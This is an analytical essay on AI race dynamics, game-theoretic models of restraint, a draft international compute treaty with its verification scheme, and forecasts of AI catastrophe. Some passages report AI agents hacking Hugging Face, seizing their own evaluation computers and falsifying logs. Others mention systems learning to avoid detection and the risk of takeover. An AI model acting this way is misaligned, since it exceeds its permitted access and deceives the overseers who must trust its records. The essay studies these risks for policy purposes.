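A person can accept the cost argument while expecting no coordination. Vincent, a concerned participant, thought that AI would take a long time to roll out, but also that incentives would push developers to let it do more without supervision. Someone else might expect AI to be cheap and extremely useful, and still think that governments will ban it after a disaster. That person might even expect falling prices to bring the disaster, and therefore the ban, sooner.

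The two arguments can work against each other. If high costs keep AI out of most workplaces, it will cause fewer accidents there, and people will have fewer warnings to react to. Vincent feared something like this. He expected economic growth to stay gradual even as AI approached very dangerous capabilities, in which case slow adoption would not reduce the danger.

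## The view that competition will defeat restraint

The concerned participants doubted that society would respond adequately to dangerous AI, and their most general reason was about incentives. In the written arguments that Rosenberg and colleagues collected, Riley said that a company will accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of great wealth, because the company keeps the gains while everyone shares the risk. Suppose releasing a system gives a company a 30% chance of earning $100 billion and a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion and the expected profit is $30 billion. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion and they still expect to gain from the release.

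Riley expected regulation to take years, and companies could also race in the meantime. Riley saw the record on nuclear weapons and climate change as a reason to doubt global rules. Vincent worried that models would "proliferate quickly to less-responsible actors". That would make restraint harder, because everyone able to build or run the system has to hold back. If each actor independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two actors but only 35% with ten.

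If one developer abandons restraint, others may follow. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic's proposals let a developer lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

Users face similar pressure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks it would be risky not to use advanced AI while other people, companies and countries were using it, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A bank or an army that believes this will want access even if it distrusts the technology.

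### When racing is the best choice

Whether competition defeats restraint depends on what each developer would do if it were sure its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each developer does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races.

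In a simple model, two equally capable developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Leaving any danger aside, each gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each developer that races also adds some probability of a catastrophe, which would reduce each developer's payoff by 50. The table shows A's payoff for different estimates of that probability. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

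| A's choice | B's choice | No danger | 2% per racer | 6% per racer | 12% per racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Hold back | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
| Race | Race | 5 | 3 | −1 | −7 |

If the estimate is 2%, A gets 7 instead of 6 by racing if B holds back, and 3 instead of −1 if B races. Racing is better either way, so both developers race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the estimate is 6%, A should hold back if B does (6 against 5) but race if B races (−1 against −3), which makes it an assurance game. If the estimate is 12%, A should hold back whatever B does.

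Only the developers' own estimate of the danger has changed. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma ends when the estimated risk reaches 4% per racer, and above 10% holding back is always best. If a developer ignores much of the harm and counts a catastrophe as a loss of only 20, perhaps because it considers only its own profits, the thresholds rise to 10% and 25%.

Even in the assurance game, restraint requires trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A should hold back when

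6p − 3(1 − p) > 5p − (1 − p)

which means that p must be above two thirds. The developers may also disagree about the danger. If A's estimate is 6% and B's is 2%, B will race whatever A does, so A will race too. At 12%, A would hold back and B would race alone. In both cases the less worried developer largely determines the outcome, so Vincent's point about less responsible actors is a serious one.

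### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a much-discussed early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

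Capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth es. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

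es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where a team that cuts safety is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or full safety if this is 1 or more. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, n is the number of teams, and e is their enmity, which is 1 when a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero if the enmity between two teams is halved. If the two teams instead know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

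In Armstrong and colleagues' model too, much of the recklessness depends on how bad developers think a disaster would be compared with losing to a rival. When e = 1, a team thinks the two are equally bad. When a team thinks a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1, and with μ = 1 as many as ten such teams would all choose full safety.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that a race to the bottom is possible but treat it as a problem that companies can solve. Cooperation becomes more likely if companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual restraint or lose more from a mutual race. It also helps if a company that holds back alone loses less, or if one that exploits a rival's restraint gains less. Drug companies also profit from being first to market, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability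 and customers are the most likely reasons they don't race to the bottom on safety.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks an understanding can expect its rivals to retaliate. This makes cooperation easier than in a single round. However, Askell and colleagues say that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, and most of the concerned group expected rapid progress.

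*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The danger depends on how far the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, either a race or mutual pacing can be stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end, so self-interest alone can lead them to hold back. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even research that almost keeps up with the firms does not rule out a race.

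This view also has a little experimental support. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe move earns more than a safe one in every round. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety can expect to earn 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Unsafe play therefore leaves both worse off once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. The experiment mainly found that players who fell behind made more unsafe choices, which suggests that a competitor who is behind may be harder to restrain than the leader. The effect may differ in size for companies or countries, which would risk much more than players in a game.

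### Whose estimate of the danger counts

These models make both groups' forecasts look slightly odd. If developers shared the concerned group's view of the danger, holding back together would probably be in their own interest, yet that group thought non-deployment unlikely. The skeptics thought it much more likely, though racing would be quite rational on their view. The concerned group's forecasts make sense if the people in charge do not share its view, or will share it too late. The skeptics' forecasts make sense if they are based mainly on cost, or on accidents that make people more cautious than the danger of extinction alone would justify.

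By late 2026, some leaders of AI companies were expressing serious concern. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, soon voiced support. But Amodei also wrote that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave authoritarian powers to build it, and this kind of belief can keep a worried developer in the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi objects that Anthropic's effort to set a good example while at the front of the race also encourages others to race.

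Christiano gave a starker warning in the first lecture, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could. He expected them to go more slowly, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. In September he had put the three-year risk at 15%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). All these figures are personal judgments, as Christiano stressed.

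Christiano evidently expected some restraint but thought it would be too weak, a view close to the concerned group's. He also argued for slowing down now, so he can't have thought competition made this impossible. If developers believed him, his warning could even help turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

But developers might agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about when the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people had to invest together to stay below a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was or what crossing it would do, their investment collapsed, even though they preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes.

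Developers could also become less worried about AI as it becomes more dangerous. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* illustrates this with a fictional debate inside an AI company. One employee fears that a larger model could lead to disaster. A colleague replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor getting to market first, and points to a chart of falling safety incidents. In the story, the incidents are falling because the systems have learned to avoid getting caught.

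### The United States and China

A government can force companies to hold back, but usually only within its own borders. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, describes the United States and China as deadlocked. The United States has little reason to limit its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). Both also see artificial general intelligence as a source of unmatched national advantage, and as a grave threat if the other gets it first. Chatham House thinks a durable system of governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating.

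The hope of winning and the fear of losing change the game in different ways. Suppose the developers in the example are countries, and the estimated danger is 6% per racer. If the payoff for racing alone, before counting the danger, is 12 instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If the payoff for being left behind is −5 instead of 0, it is still an assurance game, but each country must now be about 88% sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Two governments could therefore race even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

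Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other faces limits too. Wagman thinks enforceable limits could provide this confidence without trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, arguing that the danger makes cooperation better for both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that proponents of racing wrongly assume a prisoner's dilemma, overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing provokes the other side to race.

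Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states for which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how much the states fear losing control of AI, they may both race, both pause or face an assurance game, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to. In a fourth case the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but think that growing fear of AI is creating more, citing open letters, government actions and opinion polls. These are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Trump's strong opposition to pacing, which is more direct evidence and points the other way.

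The usual argument for racing also assumes that China would keep the same pace if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow US developers closely, for instance by training on the outputs of US models or using methods US laboratories have already shown to work. If so, a US slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would lose less by holding back alone.

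In the example, this could raise the leader's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 4 before counting the danger. A leader with an estimate of 6% should then hold back even if its rival races, because its payoff would be 1 instead of −1. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that rivalry with China makes restraint impossible. However, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from US companies. If so, Chinese developers could learn from unreleased US systems.

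### Danger without wide release

Developers might agree to keep powerful AI off the market but still use it themselves. A single company could run millions of copies on its own computers to write software, do scientific research or design a more capable successor.

In the 2023 survey, this would count as non-deployment unless it caused extinction, so the two groups' forecasts of 4% and 20.4% leave out any future in which an unreleased system kills everyone. The probability that powerful AI stays off the market, with or without a disaster, could therefore be higher than these figures. The gap between that probability and the forecast may be larger for the concerned group, which thought AI much more likely to cause extinction.

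Suppose that powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is widely deployed, and a 20% chance of never being widely deployed. If internal use is harmless, the overall risk is 8%. If internal use is half as dangerous as wide deployment, the overall risk is 9%, so restraint lowers the risk by one percentage point instead of two. Limited release probably reduces the risk of misuse more than the risk from a system that acts on its own goals, because fewer criminals or hostile governments can get hold of the system.

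Christiano and Wiblin describe a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ended up taking over the computers that ran their own evaluation. Limits on customers' access would not have prevented this. The incident is evidence that a laboratory's internal use of AI can cause harm, but much weaker evidence that it could cause a catastrophe, because the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over more widely.

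Companies can also keep competing to improve systems that they haven't released. ChinaTalk points out that capabilities can grow just as fast while a company delays release for more testing. Fudenberg and Koh find that an understanding to pace development is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress until deployment, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their model may understate the problem, since they assume that a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it.

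Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger, which seems to conflict with this result. But their race has only one round, in which learning that a rival is close gives a leader a reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, each firm also needs to see its rival's progress to make its restraint conditional on the rival's.

Outsiders currently see little of what happens inside AI companies. According to Infobae, Christiano complained that the companies hold the key information. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data but could not publish what they found.

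### Which game the developers are playing

People can change the payoffs of competition by changing the laws and contracts that shape them. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks restraint could require agreement among fewer than ten company chiefs and political leaders, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*.

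The objection works against anyone who calls a race inevitable, but Riley's argument applied only if nobody made a coordinated attempt to solve the problem. And ten people can find it hard to cooperate if each depends on others who want to win. A chief executive who slows down alone may lose investors, staff or their job. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls restraint wise but is fairly pessimistic about whether it will happen, even through domestic regulation, where the prospects look comparatively good.

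Observers cannot tell from the race alone whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because either can lead to a race. If one leading company paused in a way that its rivals could check, observers could learn a good deal from the rivals' reaction. The rivals would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma but would stop too in an assurance game.

Public support for pacing is weaker evidence than willingness to accept inspection, because a developer that intends to race would also like its rivals to slow down. A developer in an assurance game wants its rivals to see that it is holding back, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would rather inspect others and hide its own work. Chatham House describes China as refusing to let outsiders examine its models. That could be a sign of a prisoner's dilemma, but a government that wanted mutual restraint might also refuse if it feared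 espionage.

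## The view that restraint is possible if states build it

Some people expect companies and countries to race if nobody intervenes, but think governments could stop the race if they chose to. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists four ways a race between powers can end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and then stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) at about the same time. Aguirre expects war or a loss of human control unless the race stops, and he thinks no side will stop alone.

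Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Many had spent years on the extremely ambitious project of working out how to build a safe superintelligence, yet thought it hopeless to persuade governments and companies to wait. Grace wanted them to judge both plans by the same standard.

Part of the argument is that the pressure to build a technology is weaker than people assume. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, for instance, without any explicit agreement among them. Coordination can also happen without a treaty when few people are tempted to defect, just as almost nobody eats sand because almost nobody wants to. If a powerful AI would probably kill whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop most people, and countries with similar fears might separately pass similar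 laws.

The comparison with sand works only for people who think disaster very likely. A company that puts the danger at 2% may still want to race whatever its rivals do, and Grace accepts that few people are pessimistic enough for the simple case to apply. Grace's point about time is stronger. A two-year delay could be worthwhile even if powerful AI is coming anyway, because researchers could use the time, relations between governments could improve, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did when covid spread in February 2020. Grace suspects that people treat any temporary delay as worthless.

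Grace also doubted that regulators need to understand AI to slow it down, since rules written by people who don't understand a technology often slow it down. That is probably true of AI in general, but a clumsy rule could slow safety research as much as dangerous projects. Grace tentatively favored slowing down and was more confident that the idea deserved serious thought.

### A treaty in draft

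Three years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body running the treaty day to day. Scher and colleagues expect the two to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other countries. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

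The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer can use for training. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to disclose its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the ceiling is below what some developers had already used by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

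Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Owners would have to keep a cluster in a declared facility open to inspection if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes need to reach the ceiling, and their targets for registering those clusters once the treaty takes effect.

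| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

States would check satellite images, electricity use and sales records for large clusters. For smaller ones they would rely more on inspections, payments to owners who came forward, and sting operations against smugglers. The two-year target for the smallest clusters is more realistic than the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register everything. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the facilities that use them.

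Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not verify how an owner was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

The treaty would also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, let developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum.

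Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty, although those states could still rent monitored chips remotely. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, launch military strikes. A member could leave on a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and could still face attack if it later began dangerous work.

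The treaty has no end date. By contrast, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls perhaps the closest precedent, had a 15-year term and let either side leave on six months' notice. Strict exit terms make sense if a single defector could endanger everyone, but they also give a government good reason not to sign.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes much looser caps. The cap on the computing that goes into a model would start at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times Scher and colleagues' ceiling. A second cap would prevent a model from running faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Chipmakers would build controls into the hardware, so that a chip could connect only to approved chips or would stop working unless someone renewed its license. Developers of systems that combine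 high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for harm even without proof of fault. Aguirre relies on this liability because caps this high probably wouldn't stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society.

### Catching a cheat

The best reason to think either scheme could work is that a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential to producing them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but a new chip industry would take years to build and would be hard to hide.

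Chips that people already own are harder to control. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than three years to perform 10²⁶. Secret projects of this size would be slow unless their developers found better methods or learned to combine many small clusters.

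The two proposals disagree about how much the hardware can help. Aguirre thinks existing AI chips already have the features needed for a first version of the controls. Scher and colleagues think a determined government could probably defeat these controls and that secure versions are two to five years away, so they would start with on-site inspectors. Their more cautious assumption seems safer for a treaty between rivals, because states are the most likely to cheat.

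A more basic weakness is that the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own site. The Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, and the draft makes no exception for the country under suspicion. A refusal would be revealing, but each country would still depend heavily on its own spies and on whistleblowers to check the other.

It is also easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing model isn't helping to design a better one. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models were not yet good enough at research for this to matter much, but that may no longer be true. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This is a bad sign for any verification system that relies on computer records.

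Research is harder still to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism governments could use to check compliance with a research ban, but deliberately leaves open which research to ban. How many people they would need to watch depends heavily on that choice. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and at least several million have some technical knowledge of AI. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop an alternative to current methods.

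### How long the limits could last

Scher and colleagues think a US pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They want the full treaty to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades, but don't estimate how likely it is to last that long. They also say it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work.

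Better algorithms are probably the biggest threat to a long halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous system needed 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, 10²⁴ would be enough after a little over six years of progress at that rate, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do that in two years. If the research ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, reaching the same point would take about 26 years. The 10²⁷ figure is hypothetical, but the slower rate would make the limits last about four times as long whatever the starting figure.

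Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Aguirre likewise expects caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, and says they may become less relevant.

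*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between the United States and China that benefits both by lowering the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. Each still has an incentive to advance in secret, but if its rival finds out in time, the rival can restart its own program and recover its position. Suppose a cheat needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, and its rival needs five months to find the project and four to catch up. Cheating fails, because the rival catches up within nine months. If better chips cut the 12 months to eight, cheating succeeds, even though the inspectors are as good as before. Distrust could end the agreement before that point.

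A shorter pause would suffer less from these problems. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt anyone can know in advance that five years will be enough to make superintelligence safe. Governments would need another agreement to extend a short pause, but can end a long one early if it proves unnecessary.

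They also argue against waiting until AI is more dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. This is a good argument for preparing early, but governments would have to accept the burdens before they have seen the danger.

### Restraint that works and does harm

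A person can think such a treaty is feasible and still oppose it, for example because it would give a few governments a great deal of power. The United States and China would decide which research other countries could do and who could own large numbers of chips. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* similarly criticizes the two countries' current talks. It contrasts them with a September 2026 call by 22 political leaders for the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed that call. Aguirre concedes that caps on computing power would look a lot like nationalizing it within a country, but he prefers this to a government taking over the most powerful AI itself.

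Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence that obeyed its owners. This is a strong reply if developers are likely to build an obedient superintelligence soon. But Scher and colleagues think developers are more likely to lose control of it, and someone who expects AI to progress slowly can reasonably worry more about the treaty. Enforcement is also dangerous, because an attack on a suspected data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a war even if the suspicion was wrong.

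A halt would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre calls slower progress on curing disease "a real cost", but expects specialized tools to provide much of what people want. People who died during the delay would miss any later benefits. Grace also mentions the argument that advanced AI might protect humanity from other catastrophes. If those catastrophes pose a risk of 0.1% a year and AI would remove it, a 20-year halt would add about two percentage points of risk. The halt would still be worth it if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, but not if that risk was only 1% to begin with. If the risk from AI is about 0.1%, the skeptics' median forecast in 2023, a long halt would do more harm than good.

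Others fear that a halt would leave society less prepared. Grace lists several versions of this argument without endorsing them. One is that steady progress gives people time to learn what AI can do, while a halt might be followed by a sudden jump. Another is that safety research may be more useful on more advanced systems, so it might be better to save any slowdown for later. Scher and colleagues' treaty could make a jump worse, because companies could keep buying chips for permitted uses and might use them all for training if the treaty collapsed. The draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production to reduce this risk.

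Scher and colleagues answer the more general suggestion that society should build defenses and adapt by saying that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be much easier to attack with than to defend against. Defenders may also need time to catch up even where they eventually have the advantage. That is a reason to hold back the most dangerous capabilities, but people might still be able to prepare better with slightly stronger AI than the treaty would allow.

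### Possible, signed and kept

Arguments about whether restraint is possible often confuse three probabilities. A treaty might be workable if the major governments wanted it, they might sign it, and it might then hold for long enough to matter. The chance of lasting restraint by treaty is a product:

P(lasting restraint) = P(workable) × P(signed, if workable) × P(holds, if signed)

Suppose one person's figures are 90%, 5% and 50%, and another's are 50%, 45% and 10%. Both put the chance of lasting restraint at about 2%, but for different reasons. If governments signed a workable treaty tomorrow, the first person would raise the estimate to 50% and the second only to 10%.

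Most of the arguments for restraint concern whether a treaty is workable. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they say the political will did not exist. Public opinion may not be the main obstacle. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Governments have moved much less than the public. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security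 Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with declarations, hotlines and shared information about chips. These steps would make states more likely to sign, but would restrain little by themselves. Compromises can also make states more likely to sign while making the treaty less likely to work. For example, the draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centers, which might persuade generals to accept the treaty but would also give a cheating state the best place to hide violations. A frightening accident could make governments both readier to sign the treaty and more determined to enforce it.

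None of these probabilities measures the same thing as the 2023 forecast of non-deployment. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, so if their treaty succeeded, powerful AI would probably count in that survey as never developed. A pause like Plan A's would come after developers had built AI that matched top human experts, and might leave those systems in wide use. Someone who is very confident that treaties would work could therefore give non-deployment a very low probability.

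## How far beliefs about restraint change forecasts of catastrophe

At the end of the 2023 study, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12%. The skeptics also thought powerful AI was about five times as likely to exist without being widely used as the concerned participants did. If unused AI is mostly harmless, this disagreement about use must explain part of the gap in catastrophe forecasts, but simple arithmetic suggests that it explains little.

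### Exchanging the non-deployment forecasts

The concerned group gave an 88% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100, including a 4% chance that it will exist without wide deployment. That leaves 84% for widely deployed powerful AI. If every catastrophe comes from deployed systems, a 20% forecast implies a risk of about 24% once people deploy powerful AI widely. With the skeptics' 20.4% for non-deployment, the chance of wide deployment would be 67.6%, and the forecast would become

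67.6% × (20 / 84) ≈ 16%

The same exchange raises the skeptics' chance of wide deployment from 69.6% to 86%, and their forecast of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 0.15%.

If the concerned group adopted the skeptics' chance of wide deployment, the 20-point gap between their forecasts of catastrophe would shrink by about four points. If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's chance instead, it would shrink by only 0.03 points, because a change in the chance of deployment matters more to people who think deployed AI is dangerous. Ratios don't depend on which group changes its forecast. The concerned group's forecast of catastrophe is about 167 times the skeptics'. Its chance of wide deployment is only 1.2 times theirs, while its risk given wide deployment is about 138 times theirs. On a logarithmic scale, which turns these factors into amounts that add up, the difference over deployment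 makes up about 4% of the gap.

This is only an illustration, because it combines medians that may belong to different people. It also assumes that the extra non-deployment is spread evenly between futures that would have gone well and ones that would have gone badly. That is reasonable if AI goes unused because it costs too much. But if people hold back because they have seen signs of danger, most of it should fall in the bad futures. If all 16.4 extra percentage points replaced catastrophes, the concerned group's forecast would drop to 3.6%, which is still 30 times the skeptics' forecast. If they all replaced harmless futures, it would stay at 20%. The reason for non-deployment could therefore matter more than its probability.

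A bigger omission is that restraint can make deployed AI safer. If testing and gradual release halved the risk from deployed systems, the 16% would become 8%. To bring it down to 0.12%, they would have to remove more than 99% of the risk. Someone that confident in society's response could explain the whole gap this way.

### What particular policies would change

The study's conditional forecasts should include such effects. The table gives the median forecasts if each event happens by 2030 and if it does not. Participants gave the first directly, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the second from the participants' other answers. The last column shows how many percentage points the concerned group's forecast would move if the group kept its own conditional forecasts but adopted the skeptics' probability of the event.

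| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not | Effect of adopting the skeptics' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced six-month international pause | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% | +0.3 |
| At least five of twelve US policies (one-hour question) | 18% | 27.8% | 0.10% | 0.14% | −1.4 |
| At least four of twelve US policies (ten-minute question) | 20% | 22.9% | 0.10% | 0.10% | +1.4 |
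| International AI safety body with the US and China | 17% | 22.2% | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.5 |
| US testing requirement before deployment | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 17.8% | 0.20% | 0.12% | −3.1 |

The concerned group thought that some kinds of restraint would help. A pause would cut its median forecast of catastrophe by more than half, and everyone in the group who answered the ten-minute question on US policies would be less worried if governments adopted them. But the two groups' different expectations about policy explain very little of their disagreement about catastrophe. Both gave a pause almost the same low probability. They differed by 70 percentage points on the probability of a testing requirement, but the median participant in each group thought it would make no difference to the risk.

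A very large shift in beliefs about coordination would change forecasts more. A concerned participant who came to think a pause was as likely as not would forecast about a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is still more than a hundred times the skeptics' median.

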